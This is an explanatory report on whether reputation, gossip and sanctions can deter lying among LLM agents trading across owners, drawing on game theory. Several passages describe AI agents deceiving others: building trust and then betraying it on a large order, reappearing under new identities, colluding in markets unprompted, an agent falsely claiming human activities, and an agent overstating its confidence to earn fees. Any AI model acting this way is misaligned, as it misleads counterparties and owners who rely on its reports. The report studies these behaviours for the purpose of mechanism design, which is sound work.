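# Can reputation and sanctions keep communication honest among AI agents?

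## What honest communication between agents means, and what might enforce it

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and writes messages in pursuit of a goal. Companies and individuals use such agents to search, negotiate, buy and sell, and some now deal with agents that belong to someone else. The receiving agent often cannot check a message when it arrives. People have the same problem, and they limit lying by remembering who lied, punishing liars and shutting them out. Researchers in AI safety, economics and computer science are now asking whether these methods can work among AI agents.

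The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a research centre with funding from the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency, gives the example of a manufacturer's agent asking a supplier's agent for an offer on a component. The supplier's agent replies that the part meets the buyer's specification and that the company has a low carbon footprint and sound finances. The records behind all three claims are confidential. The buyer can measure the part after delivery, but it may learn about the finances only if the supplier goes bankrupt during the contract, and it may never learn about the carbon footprint. CCTI proposes cryptographic proofs that would let the buyer's agent verify a claim without seeing the supplier's records. Where no such proof exists, the buyer has to rely on the supplier's past conduct and on what the supplier would lose by lying.

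### What counts as honest

A lie, on the usual philosophical definition, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to accept as true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether language models lie under pressure, apply this to software by fixing what "believes" means. A model's belief is the answer it gives to neutral questions, when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that its answers to related questions agree. The model lies when its statement differs from that belief and serves to mislead. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate two properties that everyday speech runs together:

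- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, it believes S.
- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, S is true.

An agent with bad data can be honest and still state falsehoods all day.

The gap matters a good deal once agents have owners. Evans and colleagues describe a company spokesperson who repeats in good faith what her colleagues know to be false. Similarly, the supplier's sales department might give its agent a data sheet with the failed tests removed. The agent would then believe what it writes, but the supplier would still have deceived the buyer. A rule against only insincere statements would reward owners for keeping their agents ignorant. Evans and colleagues therefore propose a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that were unacceptably likely to be false when the AI system could feasibly have recognised this. For dealings between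 owners, it makes sense to judge the agent and its owner together. Their communication is honest when the messages match what they collectively know and intend. In a laboratory game without owners, the messages need only match what the agent itself believes and intends.

A buyer can come to believe something false in four ways. The supplier's agent may make a false claim, writing that the part meets the specification when its own test file shows otherwise. It may break a promise, for example by reserving March production for the buyer and then selling the slot to a higher bidder. Some broken promises were insincere from the start and others became inconvenient later, but in both cases the buyer sees only that the parts didn't arrive. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) treats promise-breaking as a form of deception in its own right. It places LLM agents in one-shot games where each announces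 its move before choosing it, so the researchers can check each choice against the announcement and see who gained. The agent may also mislead by omission, reporting truthfully that every part passed the pressure test but leaving out the fatigue test. Ren and colleagues exclude omissions from their measure, so a model could score well on it and still mislead buyers in this way. Finally, the agent may have made an honest error because the factory's gauge was off.

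Reputation and sanctions can respond only to what somebody later finds out, which usually isn't enough to draw these distinctions. If the buyer measures the part and finds it two millimetres too wide, the supplier's claim was false, but the measurement would be the same whether the supplier lied or made an honest error. Buyers who punish both will also punish careful suppliers who had bad luck. But if buyers forgive errors, liars will claim to have made one. Omissions are also hard to punish because there is no false statement to point to. And if nobody audits the carbon footprint, the supplier can lie about it without penalty. The threat of a sanction can therefore discourage only lies that the sender expects someone to discover. Game theory can address how likely discovery must be, and how severe its consequences, to make honesty the sender's better option.

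### Claims and reports

The supplier's sentence about the part is a claim, which is a message about the world or about the sender's own intentions or conduct. If the part arrives too wide and the buyer's agent writes to other manufacturers that this supplier ships bad parts, that message is a report, because it is about another agent's conduct. Accusations, ratings and praise are all reports.

Both are normally cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the standard theory, in which such messages may carry no information but can be informative when the interests of sender and receiver are close enough. A good track record and the prospect of further dealings can also make them more credible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues,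 2026), a study for the Australian government, instead applies the term to the deception itself, as when an agent claims to have completed a job that it did not finish. Under the economists' definition, true statements can be cheap talk too.

Reputation and sanctions depend on reports, because most of the agents that might refuse or punish the supplier never saw the delivery. But the buyer may invent a defect to get a discount, and a rival supplier may invent a dissatisfied customer. Honesty is therefore in question both when the supplier deals with the buyer and when the buyer complains to other agents. If agents believe every report, the supplier has a reason to stop lying about its parts, but its competitors also have a reason to make false complaints about it.

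### Reputation, punishment and exclusion

Reputation is what others believe about an agent's past conduct and use in deciding how to treat it. A buyer can form this belief from its own orders. Strangers have to learn it through gossip (reports to agents who did not see the conduct themselves) or from a public score. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes one agent directory, Agentverse, whose search results include star ratings. Theorists call a general form of this indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those with a record of helping others and refuse those with a record of refusing. Any such system needs an assessment rule, which fixes how an observed action changes the actor's reputation. It also matters whether all agents read the same score or each keeps its own opinion of the others, since opinions can differ under the second arrangement, called private assessment.

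An agent can also use a good reputation to deceive. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) explains that an agent with a valuable reputation can preserve it for future business or give it up for one profitable betrayal. Reid and colleagues call the patient version "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust and defects when the stakes are highest. The supplier might fill ten small orders faithfully and lie about the eleventh, which is fifty times as large. It can then drop the ruined identity and return under a new one, which is known as whitewashing. A single party can also run many identities at once to sway the ratings, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Both are old problems in online trade, but *Tempting the Agent* points out that software can now create and coordinate the identities automatically.

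A sanction is any loss that others impose on an agent because of its conduct, from a fine to expulsion. In third-party punishment, the sanction comes from someone who was not harmed and who loses something by imposing it. For example, a manufacturer that never bought a supplier's faulty part might still cancel a profitable contract with the supplier because of it. Such punishment can protect victims who are too small to retaliate or who will never deal with the supplier again. When the agent is software, it is less clear what punishment would act on. Reid and colleagues note that agent identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to them. A fine can still reach the owner, who may then instruct, retrain or replace the agent. It can influence the agent directly only if the agent weighs expected losses when it chooses what to write, and whether current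 models do so is an empirical question.

Ostracism is exclusion from further dealings. Buyers can separately take their business elsewhere, or they can be bound by a joint decision, as when a marketplace removes the supplier from its listings. Separate refusals need no organisation, and buyers lose little by refusing when other suppliers make the same part. A joint decision harms the supplier more, but someone must first establish what happened, and a mistake shuts an innocent supplier out of the whole market. Exclusion is a much weaker sanction if the supplier can find equally good customers elsewhere.

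Three failures recur across these mechanisms. Second-order free riding means benefiting when wrongdoers are punished but leaving the punishing to others. For example, every manufacturer gains when one of them disciplines the supplier, but each would prefer that another lose the contract by doing so. A false accusation is a report of misconduct that did not happen, whether the accuser was mistaken or lying. Agents collude when they coordinate to raise each other's standing or ruin someone else's, as when five suppliers trade five-star ratings.

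### Where agents of different owners meet

The technical channels for such dealings exist. In April 2025, Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common format that agents use to find one another and hand over tasks. A year later, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported production use in several industries, and the Agentic AI Foundation lists financial services and supply chains among them. The first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed "agent cards" that let the receiver verify an agent's identity. Such a signature assures the buyer that the message came from the supplier, but not that the part is the width the supplier claims.

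Support for a protocol, though, is weak evidence that strangers' agents are bargaining with each other. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that few organisations connected their agents by design and that most kept customer-facing agents under tight restrictions. Walmart uses agents to negotiate with its suppliers, but people negotiate on the suppliers' behalf. The clearest case of a market with agents on both sides and real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Over one week, Claude agents trading the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human approving any of them. The participants were colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods, which is a gentler setting than most commerce. More recently, *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), written for the software company Salesforce in December, describes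 OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse as assistants now entering everyday commerce, where they will face sales agents with competing incentives.

Training every agent to be honest surely helps, because it leaves fewer lies to catch, but the buyer cannot see how the supplier was trained. Reid and colleagues observe that a company cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of a counterparty's agent, and the owner's instructions are part of that configuration. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) add in *Virtual Agent Economies* that when many users and organisations control the agents, there may be no party that can see the state of the whole system.

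It is also unclear what good training should aim for. An agent owes its owner loyalty, and a loyal negotiator does not volunteer its client's weaknesses. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic has been asking law firms how an agent should press its client's case without disregarding the other side's interests. Lawyers have professional rules for this, but the rules for agents are so far left to their developers and owners.

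Honest agents can also spread false information. Venkit and colleagues ran 4,400 simulations in networks of 18 to 42 agents, where one or two agents were assigned to change the others' opinions. Agents that were persuaded began to repeat the argument unprompted, and fewer than 0.2% of messages admitted a change of mind. The simulations measured persuasion, not truthfulness, but a falsehood would spread the same way through agents that sincerely believe it. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that aligning agents one at a time does not guarantee good behaviour in the population, and they cite market experiments in which LLM agents colluded without being told to.

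### Cooperation and truthfulness

Agents cooperate when they act for another's benefit or for a joint gain, usually by giving something up or taking a risk. Truthfulness is about whether statements match the world. The two often go together, but neither guarantees the other. A supplier's agent that says it cannot meet a specification and will not try is truthful but uncooperative. A supplier that delivers a perfect part on time but invents its carbon figures has cooperated on the order and lied about its emissions. Agents can also be truthful and cooperative with one another while harming others, as when sellers share accurate price plans in order to overcharge buyers.

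*Project Deal* includes a harmless example of a false statement by an agent. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog. Another employee's agent replied late and said it had been busy moving into a new place. The agent was Claude, an AI model, so this was untrue, and Anthropic suspects it had slipped into playing a human online. The two agents still agreed on a date, and the employees met with the dog as planned. A study that counted only completed agreements would record this exchange as a success and miss the false statement.

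Measures of trust can also conflate honesty with cooperation. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), LLM agents negotiated repeatedly in groups and named the criteria by which they judged one another's trustworthiness. Consistency with stated priorities and willingness to compromise together received 73–77% of the weight. Consistency is at least related to honesty, but willingness to compromise is a form of cooperation, so an agent that never lied would still be rated lower if it refused to compromise. A reputation score could therefore make agents "trust" each other more, or share more money in a game, without making their claims more truthful. Most research on reputation and sanctions measures cooperation, so applying its results to lying requires an additional argument.

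### Four kinds of evidence

Mathematical models start from assumptions about agents' goals and information. They can show that a mechanism is able to work, or must fail, under those assumptions, but not that real agents meet them. Experiments with people test the mechanisms among humans, who invented them. The results may therefore depend on traits that software lacks, such as shame, anger, and usually having one body and one name. Experiments with AI agents avoid that problem, but the games are artificial, the stakes are typically points, and developers replace the models within months. Observation of systems in use, such as online marketplaces and agent registries, covers real money and real adversaries. However, the records omit lies that went unnoticed or unreported, and they include some false reports.

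## Theory: when the threat of losing trust makes truth pay

### A single meeting

Suppose the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent deal with each other only once. The supplier has no later business to protect, so the buyer can believe its message only as far as their interests agree. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how far that is, using a model in which a better-informed sender writes to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. They found that in equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender divides the values it might have observed into ranges and in effect reports only the range.

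For example, suppose the part's quality is a score from 0 to 100. Every score is equally likely, and only the supplier knows the true one. The buyer wants to order as many crates as the score, and the supplier always wants to sell ten more than that. For both, ordering too many crates is as bad as ordering too few by the same amount. Exact reports cannot last, because if the buyer believed them, the supplier would add ten points, the buyer would learn to subtract them, and the supplier would add more. But the supplier can keep reporting truthfully if the only messages are "below 30" and "30 or above". The buyer then orders the average of the reported range, which is 15 crates for "below 30" and 65 for "30 or above". A supplier with a score of 20 would like to sell 30 crates, and 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, so it reports "below 30". If the supplier wanted only five extra crates, three ranges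 could last. If it wanted 25 or more, no message would carry any information, and the buyer would order 50 crates whatever it read.

Many sales are past that limit, because the supplier wants the order however bad the part is. A supplier with bad parts will then make any claim that wins orders for a supplier with good ones, so the buyer learns nothing from it, an outcome game theorists call babbling.

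### The condition for truth

Now let the two agents trade every round, with the buyer walking away for good once it learns of a lie. Four quantities decide whether the supplier tells the truth:

- g is what a lie earns in this round beyond what the truth would earn.
- V is the value, counted from the next round, of keeping the buyer's trust.
- d is the discount factor, the weight the supplier puts on a sum one round later compared with the same sum now.
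- p is the chance that the lie comes to light and costs the supplier that trust.

A truthful supplier keeps the whole future, worth dV today. A lying supplier gains g and keeps the future only with probability 1 − p, so it expects g + d(1 − p)V. Truth pays at least as well when

g ≤ d p V.

Say the lie earns 10, each trusted deal earns 2, and d is 0.9. Then V = 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, the right-hand side is 18p, and p must be at least 10/18, or 0.56. Buyers would have to catch more than half of all such lies, even though one lie earns only as much as five honest deals. Fairly small changes make the requirement much harsher:

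| Change to the example | Future at risk, in today's value | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 0.56 |
| d falls to 0.85 | 11.3 | 0.88 |
| d falls to 0.8 | 8.0 | No chance is high enough |
| The lie earns 20 | 18.0 | No chance is high enough |
| Trust ends six rounds after the lie, not one | 10.6 | 0.94 |
| An exposed supplier can still earn 1 a round elsewhere | 9.0 | No chance is high enough |

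The delay in the fifth row matters for false claims that take a long time to be exposed, such as the one about the supplier's finances. The supplier can also keep lying during the delay. The value of d depends on the chance of another round as well as on patience. If each round has a one-in-ten chance of being the last for unrelated reasons, even a perfectly patient supplier has a d of 0.9.

Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, derives a condition of the same form for a seller who can save money by making a bad product. His model concerns product quality rather than truthful statements, but the trade-off between a gain now and trust later is the same. He also points out that repetition makes trust possible but does not guarantee it. However patient everyone is, there is also an equilibrium in which buyers expect to be cheated and refuse to pay, so sellers make no effort.

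In Cabral's treatment of lending, a borrower may repay, or run off with the loan and never borrow again. The lender can encourage repayment by cutting only the loans made when running off is most attractive, because this preserves most of the value of future loans. Halving every loan would not help, since it would halve that value along with the temptation. This suggests that a buyer could split up an unusually large order, where the temptation to cheat is greatest, and keep its ordinary orders as they are.

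Buyers must also decide how to respond to honest errors. Suppose a good part costs the seller half of what a working part is worth, one good part in ten fails anyway, and d is again 0.9. Under Cabral's equations, suspending the seller for one round after each failure is too weak to deter cheating, but suspending it for two rounds is enough. Undeserved two-round suspensions cost an honest seller about 15% of the value of uninterrupted trade, while a permanent boycott after the first failure would cost it 47%. So when buyers cannot tell a lie from a mistake, the best penalty is the mildest one that still deters cheating.

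### A known last round

Suppose both agents know that their contract ends with the twelfth order. On that order the supplier has no future orders to lose, so it lies if lying is profitable, and the buyer expects this and ignores its messages. The supplier then has no trust to protect on the eleventh order, because the buyer will disbelieve it on the twelfth whatever it does. So it lies on the eleventh order too if that is profitable, and the buyer expects this as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier order, back to the first, so none of the supplier's messages are credible.

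In everyday life, people often build a reputation early on, but some formal analyses of games with a fixed end left no room for this. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) revisited one such game, adding a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs. In Cabral's simple version, the buyer believes that one supplier in five always delivers, perhaps from principle, while the others deliver only when it suits them. If those others deliver half the time in the first round, a good delivery raises the buyer's estimate of the chance that its supplier is reliable from 20% to 33%, and a failure lowers it to zero. An opportunist therefore has something to lose even in a two-round game. In Cabral's longer version, the opportunist works harder as its record of successes grows, but still makes no effort in the final round.

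The repair depends on the buyer's doubt. Cabral finds the reverse pattern when the buyer is unsure whether a supplier is an opportunist or one that always fails. A single success rules out the second type, and the supplier then stops trying because further successes can't improve its reputation.

### Small truths and one large lie

A good record is weaker evidence of honesty when an opportunist can benefit from looking honest. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. The sender earns credibility by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and Sobel works out when the sender gains by using that credibility to deceive the receiver.

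Suppose the supplier fills ten small orders before an eleventh that is fifty times as large, and a lie would earn 2 on a small order and 100 on the large one. At the first order, the planned lie is ten rounds away, so its present value is 0.9¹⁰ × 100, or about 35. Even if buyers caught only one small lie in ten, the expected loss of 3.5 would exceed the gain of 2. Because the prospect of cheating on the eleventh order is part of the supplier's V, the condition for truth holds on all ten small orders even though the supplier intends to cheat later.

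The buyer should learn very little from those ten orders. If honest and dishonest suppliers all tell the truth when the stakes are low, ten true claims don't change the odds that the supplier is honest. A true claim is good evidence of honesty only if a dishonest supplier would have lost a lot by making it, for example by admitting something that loses a large sale.

According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the sender in such models usually builds trust early and then exploits it, which destroys trust from then on. Trust collapses less sharply when the sender's own information is imperfect. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to market insiders whose private information is sometimes wrong. Because honest insiders also make bad predictions, a dishonest one can mislead investors repeatedly without their ever being sure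 of it.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about timing. It models a seller of refurbished phones whose public score rises when the seller admits that a phone is bad and falls when a buyer catches the seller in a lie. Uncaught lies leave the score unchanged, so it overstates the seller's honesty. If the seller admits to four of eight bad phones and lies about the other four, and buyers catch one lie in four, the record holds four honest disclosures and one lie. The score then settles at 80%, although the seller is honest only half the time.

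Arcaklioglu and Eksin find that when buyers take that score at face value, the seller does best by holding it at one level with a steady mixture of truth and lies. Building the score up and then exploiting it brings no extra profit as long as every sale is worth the same and switching between honesty and lying costs nothing. It does pay when demand is seasonal. This fits the eleventh order, since building trust before a betrayal is worthwhile when some sales are much bigger than others. Their remedy is for buyers to allow for undetected lies. The seller then gains nothing by managing its score, and its best policy is either always to be honest or always to lie, so the remedy doesn't by itself make the seller choose honesty.

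### When a good name rewards a false message

In the cases so far, a sender that cared more about the future had more reason to tell the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, found a case where caring about the future makes an honest adviser lie. The adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but the decision maker suspects it might be biased towards one option.

Imagine that the buyer's agent consults an advisory agent about whether to use a large supplier or a small one, and thinks it equally likely that the adviser is honest or that the large supplier is paying it. The adviser's information is right three times in four. If paid advisers always recommend the large supplier and honest ones report what they find, Bayes' rule gives the buyer's later belief that the adviser is honest:

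- 100% if it recommended the small supplier, whether or not that was right;
- 43% if it recommended the large supplier and was right;
- 20% if it recommended the large supplier and was wrong.

An honest adviser that recommends the large supplier loses some of the buyer's trust even when it turns out to be right. If it wants the buyer to listen to its later advice, it has a reason to recommend the small supplier against its own evidence. The buyer can foresee this and will discount the recommendation. Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the present advice conveys nothing. Raising V therefore makes communication worse here, although it helped in the supplier's case.

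Morris notes that a biased adviser who wants to look honest will sometimes give unbiased advice, and that the buyer may find out which kind of adviser it has. These benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice. An adviser can also remain truthful if it can later prove what it observed, so the problem concerns judgements more than measurements. An agent that can produce a test log has less to fear from reporting an unwelcome finding than one that can offer only an assessment. The effect also depends on the kind of bias the buyer suspects. In Sobel's model, the dishonest sender always wants the opposite of what the receiver wants, rather than always favouring the same option, so an honest sender loses nothing by telling the truth.

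Experts can distort their advice even when no one suspects them of bias. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who wants only to look well informed. An evaluator later learns the truth, compares it with the report and revises its opinion of the expert's ability. In their simplest example, this rewards accuracy only when the outcome is uncertain enough.

Say an inspection agent predicts whether a batch will pass a durability test. Good inspectors read the signs correctly 80% of the time and poor ones 60%, and the two kinds are equally common, so the average is 70%. The inspector does not know which kind it is. If the buyer takes its report as sincere, a correct prediction raises the buyer's estimate of the chance that the inspector is good from 50% to 57%, and a wrong one lowers it to 33%. The inspector therefore wants to predict whichever result is more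 likely.

If 60% of batches pass, an inspector that sees signs of failure calculates that this batch has a 39% chance of passing, so it does best to predict failure. If 80% of batches pass, the same signs still leave a 63% chance of passing, so the inspector does better to predict a pass. An inspector that sees good signs also predicts a pass, so every report is the same and the buyer learns nothing, even though a warning that cut the chance of passing from 80% to 63% might have been useful. In this example, truthful reporting is possible only if the share of batches that pass is between 30% and 70%.

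When signals can take a range of values rather than just two, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that full truth-telling is impossible in all but special cases. Experts can still convey part of what they know, typically in coarse categories, and in the main examples they are tempted to shade their reports towards what the evaluator already expected. Payments tied to the report could restore truth-telling, and a different way of rewarding reputation might too. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), the receiver consults two speakers, and truth-telling by the real expert is a robust feature of equilibrium. The paper attributes the difference partly to the payoff. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the expert's payoff is reputation itself, which leaves out any choice the receiver has about how to reward two equally credible speakers.

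A related problem arises when an agent reports how confident it is. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that tells a user how likely it is to complete a task and earns a fee if she delegates the task to it. The user doesn't know how able or how honest the agent is. If she expected honest reports, she would put a failure after a confident report down to bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim confidence in a task it expected to fail, collect the fee and keep its reputation. The paper proves that honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium in its two-round game. The user sees every failure of a delegated task, but no single failure shows that the agent lied, so for this kind of claim p can be close to zero even when outcomes are public.

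### What the models take for granted

All these results depend on what others find out and when. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, focus on promises because a customer can usually see whether a firm did what it announced, whereas the facts behind a claim may be hard to verify even afterwards. In their model, each customer sees the firm's current announcement and a record of whether it kept its word before, and believes the firm may be an honest type that keeps its word whenever it can. They prove that a sufficiently patient firm can earn nearly as much as if it could bind itself in advance. One condition is that the firm usually knows, when it makes a promise, what it will be able to deliver.

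Their example separates honesty from good service. High quality earns the firm 1 in a cheap month and loses it 1 in an expensive month. The two are equally common, so a firm known for always supplying high quality averages zero. A firm known for keeping its word can instead announce low quality in expensive months, lose its customers for those months, and average 0.5. However, Fudenberg and colleagues show that the firm may be worse off if customers can see every past promise and action, because it must then also make the promises that an honest firm would have made.

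A buyer who never learns whether a supplier's messages were true can still count them. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies a receiver in this position who knows how often each message should appear. If 30% of the supplier's parts are faulty, the buyer can accept "sound" for only 70% of them and treat any further "sound" as "faulty". The supplier can then no longer gain by calling every part sound. It can still call a faulty part sound and a sound one faulty, and it will do so if it profits more from getting rid of the faulty ones. If it profits equally from every sale, Jain shows that over a long relationship it can do as well as a sender that committed in advance to a disclosure rule, although the best such rule for the sender may leave some facts hidden. This result allows for small departures from perfectly rational play. Jain notes that under a stricter definition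 of equilibrium, repetition does not help this kind of supplier.

The supplier must also be unable to escape its record by whitewashing or by finding customers who have not heard about the lie. Otherwise it loses less than V if the lie is exposed, as in the last row of the table.

Finally, the sender has to care about later payoffs. In the models, d is the weight that whoever chooses the message puts on those payoffs. An owner that plans for decades may have a d close to 1, but its LLM agent writes the message. The agent will act as though d were zero if nothing in its training or instructions makes it consider the owner's future business.

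## Theory: reputations passed on by third parties

A buyer that walks away after a lie deters the supplier only if the two would otherwise have traded again. On an open network many agents deal with each other only once, so the deterrent has to come from strangers who have heard what the supplier did. Theorists usually study this problem with the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. The two never meet again, and each moves on to a new partner. Over time every agent plays both roles.

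Suppose manufacturers' agents ask one another for test results on a component. A donor loses 1 point by looking up and sending the results, and the recipient gains 4. If everyone answers, an agent gains 3 points overall each time it makes one request and answers another. But a donor that refuses saves 1 point, and the recipient will never have the chance to refuse it in return. If other agents don't learn of the refusal, refusing is always the better choice. Indirect reciprocity can change this, because the next agent the donor asks for results may know that it refused and refuse it in turn. The game measures only cooperation, because no agent in it makes a claim about the world.

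### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998) proposed the simplest assessment rule, called image scoring. As *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* explains, the rule looks only at whether the donor helped, and ignores whether the recipient had a good or bad reputation. Donors then help partners with a good record. Let q be the chance that a donor knows its partner's record, and suppose that donors help when they don't know. Nowak and Sigmund's condition for helping to hold out against free riders is

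q > c/b.

This condition is simple to derive when the record is the partner's last action. In a group of helpers, each agent earns b − c from one turn as donor and one as recipient. A lone free rider never helps but still receives help whenever the donor doesn't know its record, so it earns (1 − q)b. Helpers earn more if b − c > (1 − q)b, which is equivalent to the condition above. In the example, helpers earn 3, and donors must know the record more than 25% of the time. The free rider earns 2 if donors know its record half the time and 3.2 if they know it 20% of the time. In the second case, helping will die out if owners copy whichever agents earn the most.

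Refusing to help known free riders keeps free riding unprofitable, but image scoring counts such a refusal against the helper like any other. With q at one half, the helper saves 1 by refusing and then faces a 50% chance of losing 4 on its own next request, so it does better to send the free rider the results. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, say such rules are unstable because donors have no incentive to withhold help from those with a low score. If donors do withhold it, they get a bad record and the next donors refuse them, so one accidental refusal can set off a long chain of refusals. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, report that image scoring leads to a population in which nobody helps.

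### Standing and the leading eight

The remedy is to consider whom the donor refused. Under rules based on standing, an agent that refuses to help a bad partner keeps its good reputation. Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004, 2006) searched systematically for such rules, using two labels, good and bad. The donor's new label could depend on its action, its previous label and the recipient's label. Combined with the possible rules for when to help, this gives 4,096 strategies. Eight of them, now known as the leading eight, can maintain nearly full cooperation and keep out free riders, provided that all agents agree on each agent's label.

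Simple Standing and Stern Judging are two of the eight. They differ in one case:

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good partner | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad partner | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good |

All of the leading eight rules also let a bad agent regain a good reputation by helping a good agent. The rules differ only in three cases, all with bad recipients: a good donor that helps, a bad donor that helps, and a bad donor that refuses. In each case the donor can be rated good or bad, which gives eight possible rules.

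*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) gives a short test for whether helping only good partners is the best policy under a shared set of labels. Let G be the amount by which helping a good partner, rather than refusing, raises the donor's chance of a good label, and let B be the corresponding amount for a bad partner. The policy is stable if bG > c and bB < c, where b is the benefit of receiving help and c is the cost of giving it. The improved chance of a good label must be worth the cost of helping a good partner but not the cost of helping a bad one. Image scoring always fails because it makes G and B equal. Under Simple Standing B is zero, and under Stern Judging it is negative. If observers assign the wrong label 2% of the time, G is 0.96 for both rules, so b needs to be only slightly larger than c. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability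 in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) describes all the stable rules for shared labels with errors, and its results reproduce the leading eight.

Everyone also earns more when good agents can refuse to help bad ones without getting a bad label. *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2013) calculated what agents earn when b is twice c and 1% of intended help fails. Agents earned 99% of the maximum under the leading eight, and 90–91% under three similar rules that were also stable but gave good agents a bad label for refusing bad ones.

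### Public gossip as an equilibrium

So far every agent has known what every donor did. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a donation game in which only the recipient sees the donor's choice. The recipient then posts a message about that choice that all agents can read. Agents care only about their own payoffs, alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice.

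If everyone knows which round is the last, all donors refuse in that round and therefore in every earlier one, as with the supplier's twelfth order. They also refuse if there are no messages. Zhu and colleagues state that with messages and no fixed end, helping can be an equilibrium if the discount factor d is at least c/b.

To see why, suppose that recipients report truthfully and that donors help anyone whom nobody has reported for refusing. A donor with a clean record that helps now pays c, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. In today's value, this stream is worth

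−c + db − d²c + d³b − … = (db − c)/(1 − d²).

A donor that refuses gets a bad report. Nobody helps it again and it has no reason to help anyone, so its future payoff is zero. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when db ≥ c, which in the example means d must be at least 0.25. When d is 0.9, a clean record is worth 13.7 to a donor about to help, but when d is 0.2 it is worth −0.2, so the donor refuses.

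The recipient has a weaker incentive to report truthfully. Other agents treat it according to its own record, so its report about the donor does not affect what it earns. Truthful reporting can still be an equilibrium, because the recipient gains nothing by lying, but a small bribe or grudge could be enough to make it lie.

The proof also overlooks a case. Suppose a donor with a clean record meets a partner that others have reported. The strategy requires the donor to refuse help, and the partner then truthfully reports the refusal. Under the strategy, the donor now has a bad record and loses future payoffs worth 13.7, so it would have done better to help. Image scoring has the same flaw. Standing fixes it because agents that read the message can check the partner's own record and excuse the refusal. The LLM agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments write free-text judgements instead of bare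 labels, so their messages can include this context.

Universal refusal is also an equilibrium. If all donors refuse regardless of the messages, a single agent that helps loses c and gets nothing back. Helping also goes unrewarded if recipients' messages are unrelated to what donors did, since donors then have no reason to act on them. Public gossip makes cooperation possible among self-interested agents, but we can't tell from the mathematics which outcome they will reach.

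Even in a population that rewards good conduct, a newcomer may fail to learn that helping others benefits it, because the reward comes later and from strangers. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (*The Reciprocity Gradient*, 2026) placed a learning agent among agents that followed Simple Standing or Stern Judging. With several standard training methods, the agent learned to treat everyone the same way. With a new method that traces how each action changes other agents' opinions and then their behaviour, it reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation.

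### How one mistake becomes a lasting disagreement

Agents with different owners may well keep their own records. Under this private assessment, two agents can apply the same rule and still reach opposite conclusions about a third. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested the leading eight rules with agents that missed some interactions and misread others, and found that most of the rules failed to sustain cooperation.

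A three-agent example in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) shows how a disagreement about one agent's reputation spreads to others. Ann's, Ben's and Cleo's agents all start by considering one another good. Ben's agent helps Ann's, but Cleo's agent mistakenly labels Ben's agent bad. When Ben's agent next asks Cleo's for help, Cleo's agent refuses, which is correct by its own records. The other two agents still consider Ben's agent good, so they see the refusal as unjustified and label Cleo's agent bad. From then on they will refuse to help Cleo's agent, and any observer that considers Cleo's agent good will judge them badly for refusing. Schmid and colleagues note that such disagreements can split a population into camps that regard each other as bad, even though everyone uses the same rule.

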